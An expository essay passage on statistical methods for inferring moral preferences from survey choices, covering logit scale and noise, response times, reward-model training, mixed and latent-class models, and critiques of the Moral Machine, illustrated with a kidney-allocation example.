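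An invented example shows how choices can reveal the penalty. Suppose cutting the tax by €300 has a utility of 1, preventing five deaths has a utility of 0.8, and rejecting a policy has a utility of zero. Without a penalty, a policy that cuts the tax but leads to five more deaths has a utility of 0.2, and 55% of answers accept it. The reverse policy, which raises the tax and prevents five deaths, has a utility of −0.2, and 45% accept it. A penalty of 0.5 lowers acceptance of the first policy to 43% but doesn't affect the second, because paying money to save lives breaks no taboo. With ordinary weights alone, the two acceptance rates add up to 100%, while with the penalty they add up to 88%.

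Chorus and colleagues concluded that their respondents had a significant and sizeable aversion to taboo trade-offs. The evidence from the simplest version of the model is weaker. Adding the taboo trade-off penalty noticeably lowered the weight on deaths but improved the log-likelihood by only 1.7 points, less than the 1.92 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with even one extra parameter.

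A penalty also probably does not represent a refusal. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 is worth as much as €150 off the tax, so a large enough tax cut would always make up for it. Someone who regards the trade as taboo would refuse it however large the tax cut. The penalty estimated from her answers would grow towards infinity, which is the separation problem from the first section. A moderate penalty for the whole group may mean that everyone is somewhat reluctant, or that a few people always refuse and the rest do not mind.

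### From what people choose to what is right

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and measured exactly what people hold to be morally important, they would still not know who should get the kidney. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker blame some confusion here on the word "values", which can mean either what people care about or the principles that are actually right. Surveys can establish what people care about, but inferring from this which principles are right commits what the three call the naturalistic fallacy. No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be done, so the fact that few people are honest, for example, does not make dishonesty ethical.

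One way to repair such an argument is to add the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people often behave badly. Most cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. Developers can leave such behaviour out of the data, but then the machine's ethics come from the developers' principles, which they need to state and defend.

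Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply the argument to the Moral Machine. Using its fitted utilities to summarize a culture's preferences involves no fallacy. But if the culture assigns less value to an ethnic minority, a car that follows the summary will do so too. The website's designers could answer that race does not appear in their scenarios. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that leaving it out was itself an ethical choice, and that the result is neither an accurate picture of the culture nor an ethical standard. Asking people first which attributes ought to count, as Freedman and colleagues did, improves the survey but does not solve the problem, because the answers are still facts about what people think.

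The criticism is sound, but it applies to fewer people than one might expect. Neither Awad and colleagues nor Freedman and colleagues claimed that their results settled policy, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out that even Noothigattu and colleagues did not equate their system's "credible" decisions with ethical ones.

The critics also see a role for observation. They propose that ethical principles set conditions an action must meet, and that researchers often have to study people's beliefs, preferences and behaviour to find out whether it meets them. They even allow that fitted utilities may roughly indicate what a utilitarian should count.

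Fitted weights can therefore inform a decision without settling it. A hospital might hold that when medical reasons leave two patients tied, it ought to follow the public's considered moral priorities. This premise is much narrower than the one that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject, and the hospital could add exceptions, for instance for race. A fitted model could then help show what those priorities are, provided there was separate evidence that its weights reflected considered moral views and not self-interest or a dislike of acting. The hospital would still have to defend its premise to the patient who lost the tie-break, and the model's accuracy would not help it do so.

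## The scale of utility and the noise in choices

Even if respondents weigh years of life and dependents exactly as the kidney model assumes, and for purely moral reasons, their fitted weights will depend on how consistently they answer as well as on their values. People who answer more consistently get larger weights, so a hospital that compared the priorities of two communities could easily mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in values.

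### What choices leave open

In the random utility model, a person picks patient A when

V(A) + ε(A) > V(B) + ε(B)

where ε(A) and ε(B) are the random terms. Adding 3 to both utilities still makes no difference, and neither does multiplying all four terms by 2. Someone with doubled utilities and doubled random terms would therefore make the same choice every time, and even unlimited data could not show which set of numbers is hers.

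The logit formula in the first section hid this because it used random terms of a standard size. If σ is their size relative to that standard, the full formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / σ))

Choices can reveal only the weights divided by σ. The scale is the size of all the weights relative to the random term. The table applies the formula to the original choice between patients A and B.

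| Weight on a year | Weight on a dependent | σ | Share choosing A | Years per dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 62% | 5 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 2 | 62% | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 73% | 5 |

Doubling both weights raises A's share from 62% to 73%, and halving the noise σ has the same effect. A dependent is worth five years in every row, because dividing one weight by the other cancels σ.

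Statistical software avoids the ambiguity by setting σ to 1. Li and Xu do the same for the plain weighted sum and describe the two extremes. As σ approaches zero, the respondent always picks the patient with the higher utility, however small the difference. As σ grows without limit, A's share approaches 50% and the answers carry no information about utilities. The fitted weights then approach zero, even if the respondent has firm views but isn't reading the questions.

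### A gap in values or a gap in attention

Suppose people in two countries have the same values, with weights of 0.10 on a year and 0.50 on a dependent, but half of the answers in the second country are random clicks. When two patients differ only by one dependent, 62% of answers in the first country favour the patient with the dependent. In the second country 56% do, halfway between 62% and 50%. A logit model fitted to the second country's answers gives a weight of about 0.25 on dependents, and the weight on years also falls by about half. The ratio of the weights still implies that a dependent is worth about five years in both countries, but someone who compared only the weights on dependents would wrongly conclude that the second country cares half as much about them.

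Random clicking affects answers somewhat differently from a larger random term. An option with a utility lead of 4 gets 98% of answers in the first country but only 74% in the second, about the share that a lead of 1 would produce in the first. In a survey full of easy questions, the second country's estimated weights could therefore be around a quarter of their true size.

The average effects in the Moral Machine study have the same weakness. The age effect of 0.49 would fall to about 0.25 if half the answers were random clicks. A country with many careless respondents would show weaker preferences on every factor. A weak preference on one factor is therefore better evidence of different values when the same country has strong preferences on others.

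Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, illustrated the problem with data on the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists at American universities. In separate logit models, each additional article raised the odds of promotion by 7.6% for men and 3.5% for women. Universities may have given women less credit for the same work, but the gap could also arise if women's promotions depended more on unrecorded factors, which would shrink every weight in their model. All five weights were smaller for women, and Allison thought this explanation plausible because women's careers varied more.

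To test the idea, Allison fitted a model in which men and women had the same underlying weights but different amounts of noise. The estimated noise was 26% smaller for men. Letting all the weights differ between men and women did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13), nor did letting only the weight on articles differ. The data are therefore compatible with equal credit for equal work, but samples of this size could easily miss a real difference, and Allison told readers to draw no conclusions about promotion from the example.

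In marketing research, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere had made the same point about noise in 1993. They proposed first checking whether two groups' weights are proportional, and comparing the amount of noise only if they are.

Researchers cannot estimate separate weights and separate noise for both groups without a further assumption. Suppose the fitted weights on a year and a dependent are 0.10 and 0.50 in one country, and 0.05 and 0.50 in another. If both countries are equally noisy, people in the second care half as much about years. If the second country is twice as noisy, its people care just as much about years and twice as much about dependents. Both accounts predict the same choices. Allison's solution is to assume that at least one weight is the same in both groups, which fixes the noise and makes the other weights comparable. In the kidney case, this would mean assuming that the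 two countries care equally about years of life, for example, although the survey was meant to find that out. Comparing ratios doesn't require this assumption. The ratios show that a dependent is worth five years in one country and ten in the other, but not whether this is because dependents matter more or years matter less.

### What the noise may be

The random term covers everything that makes an answer depart from the weighted sum, and some of it has moral content. For example, four people who usually favour patient A might choose B today for different reasons. One misreads the number of years. Another considers the two patients equally deserving of the kidney. The third wonders whether B's dependent is a small child, which the question doesn't say. The fourth has concluded, after a week of such questions, that dependents should count for more.

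A logit model treats these four answers alike, but a hospital should distinguish between them. It would want to disregard the misreading. It might respond to the second person's indifference by drawing lots, and to the third person's question by recording the ages of dependents. The fourth person's new view may be the best evidence of what she values.

Unlisted considerations also shrink the weights on the listed ones. In Allison's formula for the probit model, if an unlisted factor is independent of the listed ones and its effect is s times as large as the model's random term, every weight is multiplied by 1/√(1 + s²). When s is 1, the weights fall to 71% of their size. A survey that listed the ages of dependents could therefore produce a larger weight on years of life than one that left them out, even if the respondents and their values were the same.

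### The same questions for two weeks

Asking people the same question repeatedly shows how much of the noise comes from individuals contradicting themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this in the ten-session experiment that supplied the choices for the two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues. Six of the 60 pairs appeared in every session over two weeks, with the patients and attributes reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize. The researchers expected participants to agree almost unanimously on three of these pairs and disagree on the other three. They measured a participant's stability on a pair as the share of times she made her more common choice, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

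In Study Two, with 52 participants in the analysis, average stability was about 99% on the uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones. Only five participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. In Study One, with 19 participants, two of the three supposedly controversial pairs divided people rather little, and stability on the three was between 90% and 95%. According to the paper's abstract, participants changed their answers to controversial questions around 10 to 18% of the time. The figures for individual pairs are mostly at the lower end of that range or below it.

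These results bear on the disagreement between McFadden and the psychologists about what is random. One controversial pair in Study Two split the answers 53% to 47%. If every participant had chosen at random with those odds, average stability over 10 to 20 repetitions would have been about 60%, but it was 86%. Most participants had a usual answer, and the split was so even mainly because they disagreed with one another, as McFadden's reading implies. But 14% of answers went against the participant's usual choice, so individuals' choices were not fully deterministic.

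Haste does not seem to explain these changes, since participants took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that differed from their usual choice on the same pair and 9.1 seconds over the rest. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one uncontroversial pair differed on all five attributes and stability was still 99%. A better explanation is that some choices were close. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each participant's answers and found that, on the controversial pairs, participants were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

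A random utility model predicts this pattern, but indifference would also produce it. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who sees little reason to prefer either of two patients can pick a different one each time and still be following a consistent strategy. They add that the patients are not indifferent to the choice, so an AI system that helps with such decisions should model when the people choosing are indifferent.

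The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. In Study Two, logistic regressions from two sessions with the same participant agreed on 83% of pairs, while those for two different participants agreed on 78%. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models for different participants used answers from all their sessions. The same-participant models each used a single session of about 60 answers, which makes their predictions less reliable. When the researchers simulated participants who applied one fixed rule without error, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

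Boerstler and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as evidence that participants changed how they decided from one session to the next. Noise could also explain it. The simulated participants' choices contained no random error, so a real participant with fixed weights and an ordinary random term would also fall below 89%.

### When people change their minds

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same kind and asked which changes in people's answers an AI system should respect. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, judging patients described by eight attributes. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient.

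The researchers classified participants by how stable their answers were and by how well the models from their different sessions agreed. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Their choices fit two explanations. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have become tired and stopped reading everything, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence of their values.

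The largest group, of 153 people, had unstable answers and unstable models. Keswani and colleagues report that these participants substantially changed the importance they gave to different attributes. This result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the changes between successive sessions, so it can only grow. Noisy answers would also make the estimated importance of each attribute vary, even if the participant's values stayed the same.

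Predictions provide better evidence of real change. The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the unstable group, errors became significantly more frequent over time in three of four comparisons. Constant noise would have produced a constant error rate, so something about these participants changed. They could still have just become tired and answered more noisily. Training on late sessions and predicting early ones would help to separate the two explanations. If participants' views changed, errors should increase with the gap between sessions in either direction, whereas if they became tired, their early answers should be the easiest to predict.

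Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people change their answers, and that researchers need to also collect reasons. This seems right, although people's accounts of their decisions are also imperfect evidence, as Hoffman's interview with psychologist D suggests.

### Measuring the noise

Researchers can address noise without asking for reasons, most directly by repeating questions, as these studies did. Repetition shows how often a person contradicts herself, provided that she doesn't remember her earlier answers or change her views in between. It can't remove a bias that she brings to every session, such as a wish to appear kind.

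A heteroskedastic model, in which the size of the random term varies, can be estimated from ordinary survey data. The noise might depend on the respondent's country, for instance, or on how many attributes differ between the patients. Allison's model of promotions is of this kind. The weights from such a model are comparable only if the researcher is right about what affects the noise and which weights stay the same. Noise may also differ between individuals within a country, which is harder to model when each person has answered only a few questions.

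### What response times add

Both remedies usually also assume, as the logit model does, that the random terms are equally likely to favour A or B by any given amount. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without any assumption about the shape of the noise, choice shares do not even show which option has the higher utility. For example, suppose that in 62% of answers A's total exceeds B's by 1, and in the other 38% B's exceeds A's by 3. Most answers favour A, but A's total minus B's averages 0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 3 = −0.52, so B has the higher systematic utility.

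Such lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one of the paper's examples, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, although the gamble has a slightly higher average utility.

The paper's solution relies on a well-established regularity: people answer faster when one option is clearly better. Assume that the time an answer takes depends on the difference between the two totals at that moment, and that larger differences give faster answers. Let p be the share of answers that favour A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A answers and B answers that people give within t seconds. The theorem says that A's systematic utility is at least as high as B's if, for every t,

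p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t)

If the researcher stopped the clock at any moment, A would have received at least as many answers as B.

Faster answers come from larger differences, so the condition implies that for any amount d, A leads by more than d at least as often as B does. A's average lead over B is the integral, over all positive values of d, of the probability that A leads by more than d minus the probability that B does. If this gap is never negative, the average can't be negative either. In the lopsided example, B's 38 answers would all arrive first because they come from the larger difference. The condition would fail when B was ahead by 38 to 0, and the researcher would have no grounds for ranking A above B.

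The theorem does not require knowing exactly how speed depends on the difference. A researcher who trusts the logit model also loses nothing by using the theorem, apart from the usual sampling error, because any model with symmetric noise produces data that meet the condition if the assumption about speed holds.

When the noise is symmetric, response times can also help predict choices between options a person has never compared. If she quickly picks A over C but slowly picks A over B, then B is probably closer to A in utility than C is, and she should prefer B to C. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested a statistical version of this reasoning on two sets of choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices in one set and 72% in the other, while no standard method exceeded 60% and 59%, respectively. The advantage disappeared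 in a second test, which predicted how often people would choose each option and assumed the noise had the same distribution for every pair.

Response times may be useful for moral choices too. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found that response times help to predict whether a person will repeat or reverse a choice, and unstable answers in the kidney study also tended to be slower. Comparing response times between people is riskier. In the later kidney study, participants with unstable answers and unstable models answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models. The faster group's speed may have reflected a lack of thought more than strong preferences.

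This matters for comparisons between groups. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) extended the method to surveys in which each person answers a question once. They tested it on questions with known answers, such as which of two lines is longer, then surveyed a representative UK sample about social issues. On almost 40% of the questions, response times contradicted a statistically significant difference in how often the groups chose each answer. The researchers suspect that in several of these cases, people gave the answer they thought was socially acceptable.

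The method could in principle show whether people in two countries differ in how strongly they feel about dependents. But it treats a group's preference as the average of its members' utilities, which requires the same unit of utility for everyone. It also requires a given response speed to indicate the same strength of preference in both groups. If respondents in one country read more slowly, their preferences would seem weaker unless the researchers adjusted for reading speed.

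### Strength of preference in reward models

Developers who fit reward models often lack more basic information. People often see each pair of AI responses only once, so nobody can observe how consistently they prefer one response to the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to fill this gap with response times and other signs of how strong a preference is.

When it uses response times, their method groups comparisons by annotator and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger differences in score. Suppose a group contains k comparisons, and s₁, s₂, …, sₖ are the score differences in favour of the responses the annotator chose. The probability that comparison 1 comes first in the ranking is

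exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ) + exp(0))

The remaining places work the same way, each time without the comparisons already ranked. The term exp(0) stands for an artificial entry with a difference of zero. The method always puts this entry last, which encourages the reward model to score the chosen response higher. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model again. The method uses only the order within each annotator's answers, so it doesn't matter if some annotators are slower than others.

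In simulations where response times did reflect strength of preference, the method matched the standard reward model using 61% to 83% of the data. Response times were no use on MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI responses, possibly because the recorded times also included rating and justifying the preferences. Asking workers whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

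The researchers had more success when they ranked comparisons by how much the four annotators of each pair agreed. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points, and the method matched the standard model's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. However, agreement is an ambiguous sign of how strong the annotators' preferences are. If four annotators split two against two, they may all find the responses about equally good, or two may strongly prefer one response and two the other. In either case, the method pushes the reward model towards giving the two responses similar scores.

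## Telling different values from different noise

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one answer per person cannot show whether individuals choose at random or differ from one another, however many people answer. They also prove that an even split could instead come from people who would rather not choose at all.

Asking people the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement from chance. If everyone decides by tossing a coin, a person contradicts her own earlier answer as often as she contradicts a stranger's. If the population is firmly and evenly divided, she disagrees with half of all strangers but never with herself. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often people disagree with others and how often they disagree with themselves measures the lasting part of the disagreement, provided that their views are stable and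 chance affects their two answers independently. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues showed such a gap, so they differed in some lasting way. But that difference could be in how noisily they answer rather than in what they value.

### Letting the weights vary

The mixed logit model is a logit model whose weights vary from person to person according to some distribution, often a bell curve. Its choice probability is the average of the ordinary logit probabilities over that distribution. Suppose half the population gives a year of life a weight of 0.10 and a dependent a weight of 0.50, and so chooses patient A from the first section 62% of the time. The other half gives a year of life the same weight but a dependent a weight of 2.00, and chooses A 27% of the time. The mixed logit then predicts that A gets 45% of answers overall. Kim and colleagues fitted a model of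 this kind to Moral Machine answers.

In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model arbitrarily closely under mild conditions, such as ties almost never occurring. The proof approximates people's true utility functions with polynomials in the attributes, whose coefficients vary from person to person. It then adds Gumbel terms so small that they hardly affect any choice.

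This flexibility changes what a good fit means. In the section on measures of fit, 63% of respondents chose patient a over b, 58% chose b over c and 72% chose c over a. No Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this circle, but a mixture of people with perfectly ordinary rankings can:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 28% |
| b, c, a | 30% |
| c, a, b | 35% |
| c, b, a | 7% |

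A mixed logit could therefore fit these shares almost perfectly even if every respondent counted attributes and made cyclic choices herself, because the shares alone don't show which respondent gave which answers. A sufficiently flexible mixed logit fits almost any pattern that a population of consistent people could produce, so a good fit is weak evidence about which consistent people, if any, produced the pattern.

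The mixed logits that researchers use in practice are less flexible than the theorem allows. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, complain that practitioners widely misread the theorem as covering models with weights that follow a bell curve. It covers them only if that is the right distribution. The theorem also allows as many polynomial terms as necessary, but most applications use a plain weighted sum. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, show that for a fixed list of options, a weighted sum with varying weights can imitate every random utility model only if, roughly, the number of attributes is at least the number of options minus one. The nine kidney patients, described only by years and dependents, would need eight attributes. In an application to DVD sales with four products and two attributes,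 a weighted sum could not produce half of all possible rankings.

A researcher can add terms to escape these limits, but then several distributions of weights may fit the data equally well. McFadden and Train warn that their theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that anyone can estimate it. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies the mixed logit to language model training, describes the same trade-off between making the distribution realistic and being able to identify it.

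### The dispute over scale

Some marketing researchers, including Jordan Louviere, suspected that much of the variation in people's weights was really variation in noise. As the previous section explained, noisier choices shrink all of a person's weights by the same factor. Fiebig and colleagues, who include Louviere, tried to measure both kinds of variation in one model, which the journal Marketing Science published in 2010. In their generalized multinomial logit model, person n has the weights

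βₙ = σₙβ + γηₙ + (1 − γ)σₙηₙ

Here β is the list of average weights and ηₙ is the person's own departure from it, which usually follows a bell curve. Her scale, σₙ, is always positive, averages 1 across people and multiplies every average weight. (The σ in the previous section measured noise, so it was large where σₙ is small.) The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the scale also multiplies her personal departure. The formula reduces to an ordinary mixed logit if everyone's scale is 1, and only scale varies if nobody departs from the average weights.

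The researchers fitted the model to ten sets of survey choices about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays and charge cards. Models with varying scale beat the ordinary mixed logit in all ten on two criteria that penalize extra parameters. Scale also seemed to account for more of the variation in choices about medical tests and phones than in those about pizza, and the researchers tentatively suggested that it matters more when the options are complex. If that is right, moral dilemmas would be an obvious place to look for differences in scale.

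An invented population shows why such a result is hard to interpret. Half its members have fitted weights of 2 on each of two attributes, and the other half have weights of 0.5 on each. The table gives the share of answers that favour the first patient.

| How the first patient compares with the second | Weights (2, 2) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit better on one attribute | 88% | 62% |
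| One unit better on both | 98% | 73% |
| One unit better on one, one unit worse on the other | 50% | 50% |

The first half may care four times as much about both attributes than the second half does, with everyone's answers equally noisy. Or everyone may care equally, with the second half's answers four times as noisy. Or the first half may care twice as much and answer with half the noise. All three accounts imply exactly the percentages in the table, and they make the same predictions for any other choice between patients described by these attributes. Repeating the questions would not distinguish them, because all three predict that the first half will answer more consistently.

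Fiebig and colleagues recognized that variation in scale is observationally equivalent to a particular kind of variation in weights, and wrote that the two are just different ways of specifying how weights are distributed. But the parameters' names make it easy to read more into the model, and other researchers soon claimed that it could separate scale from taste.

In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), Hess and Rose argued that these efforts were misguided. Choices depend only on the product of a person's scale and her underlying weights, so researchers can estimate only the distribution of that product. A model with a separate scale may fit better just because multiplying two random quantities produces a more flexible distribution. That distribution can have longer tails, for example, which helps the model describe people who almost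 always decide by one attribute.

Hess and Rose tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in a Danish survey. Each choice was between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. When the weights followed bell curves, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood by about 300 with one extra parameter, which looks like strong evidence that scale varies. They then gave the weights a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of each weight follows a bell curve. The product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so a separate scale no longer changes the shape of the distribution. The last column below gives the median value of an hour's travel time implied by their estimates.

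| Weights on time and cost | Separate scale? | Log-likelihood | Median value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | No | −9,462.8 | 21 kroner |
| Uncorrelated | Yes | −9,326.5 | 26 kroner |
| Correlated | No | −9,326.7 | 26 kroner |
| Correlated | Yes | −9,323.9 | 27 kroner |

The last three models are formally equivalent, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences in fit to simulation error. But a researcher who stopped at the second model would report large and highly significant variation in scale, even though that variation is statistically indistinguishable from zero in the fourth model, which describes the same choices equally well.

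### One parameter for every correlation

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains that the scale parameter picks up correlation among the weights people place on attributes. If scale varies, people with a large weight on one attribute tend to have large weights on all of them. But weights can be correlated for other reasons. Anglers who care more than average about how many fish a site has also tend to care more about how attractive it is. Similarly, respondents who are moved by a patient's dependents may also be moved by the years of life at stake.

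With ten attributes, there are 45 correlations between pairs of weights. The generalized model, as researchers normally use it, has one scale parameter for all of them, and the estimate of that parameter reflects whatever correlation it can represent. A statistically significant scale parameter therefore does not show that people differ in how noisily they answer. An ordinary mixed logit also captures variation in scale if it lets all the weights be correlated, although many published papers say it does not.

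Hess and Train allow one cautious conclusion from comparing a mixed logit with free correlations to the restricted model. If the mixed logit doesn't fit significantly better, the data are compatible with scale being the only source of correlation, but also with other sources that the sample was too small to detect.

This objection applies to random variation in scale. A researcher with separate information about noise, such as the conditions under which people answered, may be able to learn more. Hess and Rose encourage such work, but warn that measured characteristics can also reflect differences in taste.

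### What remains knowable

The ratio of a person's weights does not depend on her scale. In the invented population, everyone would trade one unit of the first attribute for one unit of the second, whichever account is true. In the Danish data, the three equivalent models differ on scale but give a median value of 26 or 27 kroner for an hour, with nearly the same spread around that median.

But even ratios depend on the model. Hess and Rose also fitted a model in which people differed only in scale. It improved on the log-likelihood of a plain logit by 1,121 with one extra parameter, but lowered the estimated value of an hour from 38 kroner to 9. Because the model gave everyone the same ratio, the scale parameter absorbed real differences between people, and the estimated ratio was distorted as well. Someone who judged the model by its improvement in fit would have trusted a figure about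 a third of the one from the better models.

To estimate how ratios are distributed, a researcher can divide all of a person's weights by one of them, such as the weight on years. This requires the chosen weight to have the same sign for everyone, as *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) points out. If a few people put almost no weight on years, their ratios become very large. Someone with a weight of 0.50 on a dependent and 0.001 on a year would trade 500 years for one dependent. Hess and Train note that when the denominator weight follows a bell curve that spans zero, the average ratio is undefined. The median ratio usually still makes sense.

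Another approach treats a person's weights as an arrow and estimates only its direction. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) gives every arrow a length of one and estimates the distribution of directions without assuming a particular shape, such as a bell curve. The weights (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) point the same way, so they count as one set of values. According to *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018), the arrows must all lie within one hemisphere. The kidney case would meet this condition if everyone counted extra years in a patient's favour, however much they disagreed about dependents.

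### What pairs of options conceal

Comparing options two at a time can also hide which ones appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a probit model, in which people's utilities are normally distributed and may be correlated across options. Two patients' utilities are positively correlated if people who favour one also tend to favour the other.

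The researchers prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations imply the same pairwise shares. This is plausible because three options produce only three pairwise shares, while the model has four unknown numbers even after fixing the arbitrary zero and unit of utility.

The clearest case is when all the average utilities are zero, because every pair then splits 50 to 50, whatever the correlations are. For example, the choices might involve a young patient, a, and two older patients with children, b and c. In one population, people's utilities for the three are independent and equally spread out. In another, half the people prioritize youth and half prioritize parents, and everyone is nearly indifferent between b and c.

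| | Independent utilities | Youth against parents |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the first patient in any pair | 50% | 50% |
| Share choosing a from all three | 33% | 50% |
| Share choosing b from all three | 33% | 25% |
| Share choosing c from all three | 33% | 25% |
| Chance that someone who chose b over a also prefers c to a | 67% | almost 100% |

The two populations would look identical in a survey that pooled people's choices between pairs of options, even though only one is split by a moral disagreement. Asking people to pick the best of three options distinguishes them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the averages and correlations in their model, for any number of options.

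They also simulated people with zero average utilities and strong correlations. Each model was given a person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others she would prefer. A probit model trained on pairs was right about 50% of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. In a simulation with no correlations, the model trained on pairs estimated some anyway. The gains on real data were small. Accuracy in predicting sushi preferences rose from 65% to 68% in the data set where everyone had ranked every item, while on films the new model mostly did about as well as an ordinary logit, which ignores correlations. The researchers explain that differences in average popularity dominate these data.

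Their theorem is about pooled shares, so it does not apply to every survey that uses pairs. If the same person compares a with b, b with c and a with c, and her utilities stay the same throughout, her answers amount to a ranking of all three. To get such rankings, the researcher has to record who gave which answers and ask each person enough related questions.

### Correlated moral principles

The Moral Machine model of Kim and colleagues estimates how weights, such as those on infancy and pregnancy, vary together. The researchers interpret the variance of a weight as how much opinion about that principle differs within a group, and the covariance between two weights as how strongly the values are related.

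This is plausible, but variation in scale would also make the weights vary together. If all respondents had the same values but some clicked through the dilemmas carelessly, the weights on infancy and pregnancy would each vary a good deal and be strongly correlated. In the invented population with weights of (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), the correlation is perfect.

Variation in scale alone cannot explain a negative correlation between two weights that are positive on average, because it can only make them rise and fall together. But estimating correlations takes a lot of data. Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents. With 18 weights, there are 153 correlations to estimate, or about eight answers for each, so the results probably depend a good deal on the model's starting assumptions.

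None of this undermines the predictive claim. Someone whose answers imply a high weight on infancy will probably favour pregnant women too, whether because she cares about both or because she answers carefully. Which explanation is right matters only when a researcher describes the estimates as showing the structure of a society's moral principles.

### Moral types

Latent class models are mixed logits that replace the continuous distribution of weights with a few classes. The model estimates each class's size and weights. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, used one to represent moral disagreement in an AI system. They fitted it to the answers of the 99 respondents in the taboo trade-off study of transport policies. The table shows how strongly each class counts an increase in each attribute against a policy. One unit is €300 of tax, 20 minutes of travel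 time, 100 serious injuries or 5 deaths.

| Class | Share | Tax | Time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Financially-driven" | 14% | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "Want-it-all's" | 65% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| "Efficient" | 22% | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Different amounts of noise cannot explain these classes, because the ratios between their weights also differ. Avoiding five deaths is worth about €66 of tax to the first class, €437 to the second and €106 to the third. The different ratios are better evidence of different priorities than different-sized weights alone would be.

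The names of the classes are less secure. Martinho and colleagues write that people in the first class care only about tax, because no other weight in it is statistically significant. But the class contains only about 14 people, and its weight on deaths narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. A larger sample might show that these people care about deaths too. The researchers also chose to stop at three classes because they found more too hard to interpret, although the Bayesian information criterion was still improving at four. After a mixed logit with continuously varying weights gave unreliable results, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used the same criterion to settle on four classes of preferences about ethical principles for AI, which the researchers again named themselves.

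Noise also affects the AI system's decisions. Martinho and colleagues multiply each class's utility for a policy by the size of the class and add the results. This system and one based on a single set of weights made different choices in 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies. A class whose members answer more consistently has larger weights, and so more influence on the total. With the fitted weights, the combined system treats five deaths as equivalent to about €266 of tax. If the "Want-it-all's" had held the same values but answered with twice as much noise, their weights would have been half as large, and the figure would have fallen to about €206.

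## How the questions asked shape the weights

If the same people answer two surveys about the same attributes, the fitted weights can differ even though nobody has changed their mind or become careless. Adding one answer option can be enough to cause this.

### Answers the survey does not allow

The Moral Machine website makes visitors choose which group dies. Bigman and Gray suspected that this format hides a preference for treating people equally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature such as age or gender. Of these people, 1,129 had to say whom the car should kill to save the others. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally.

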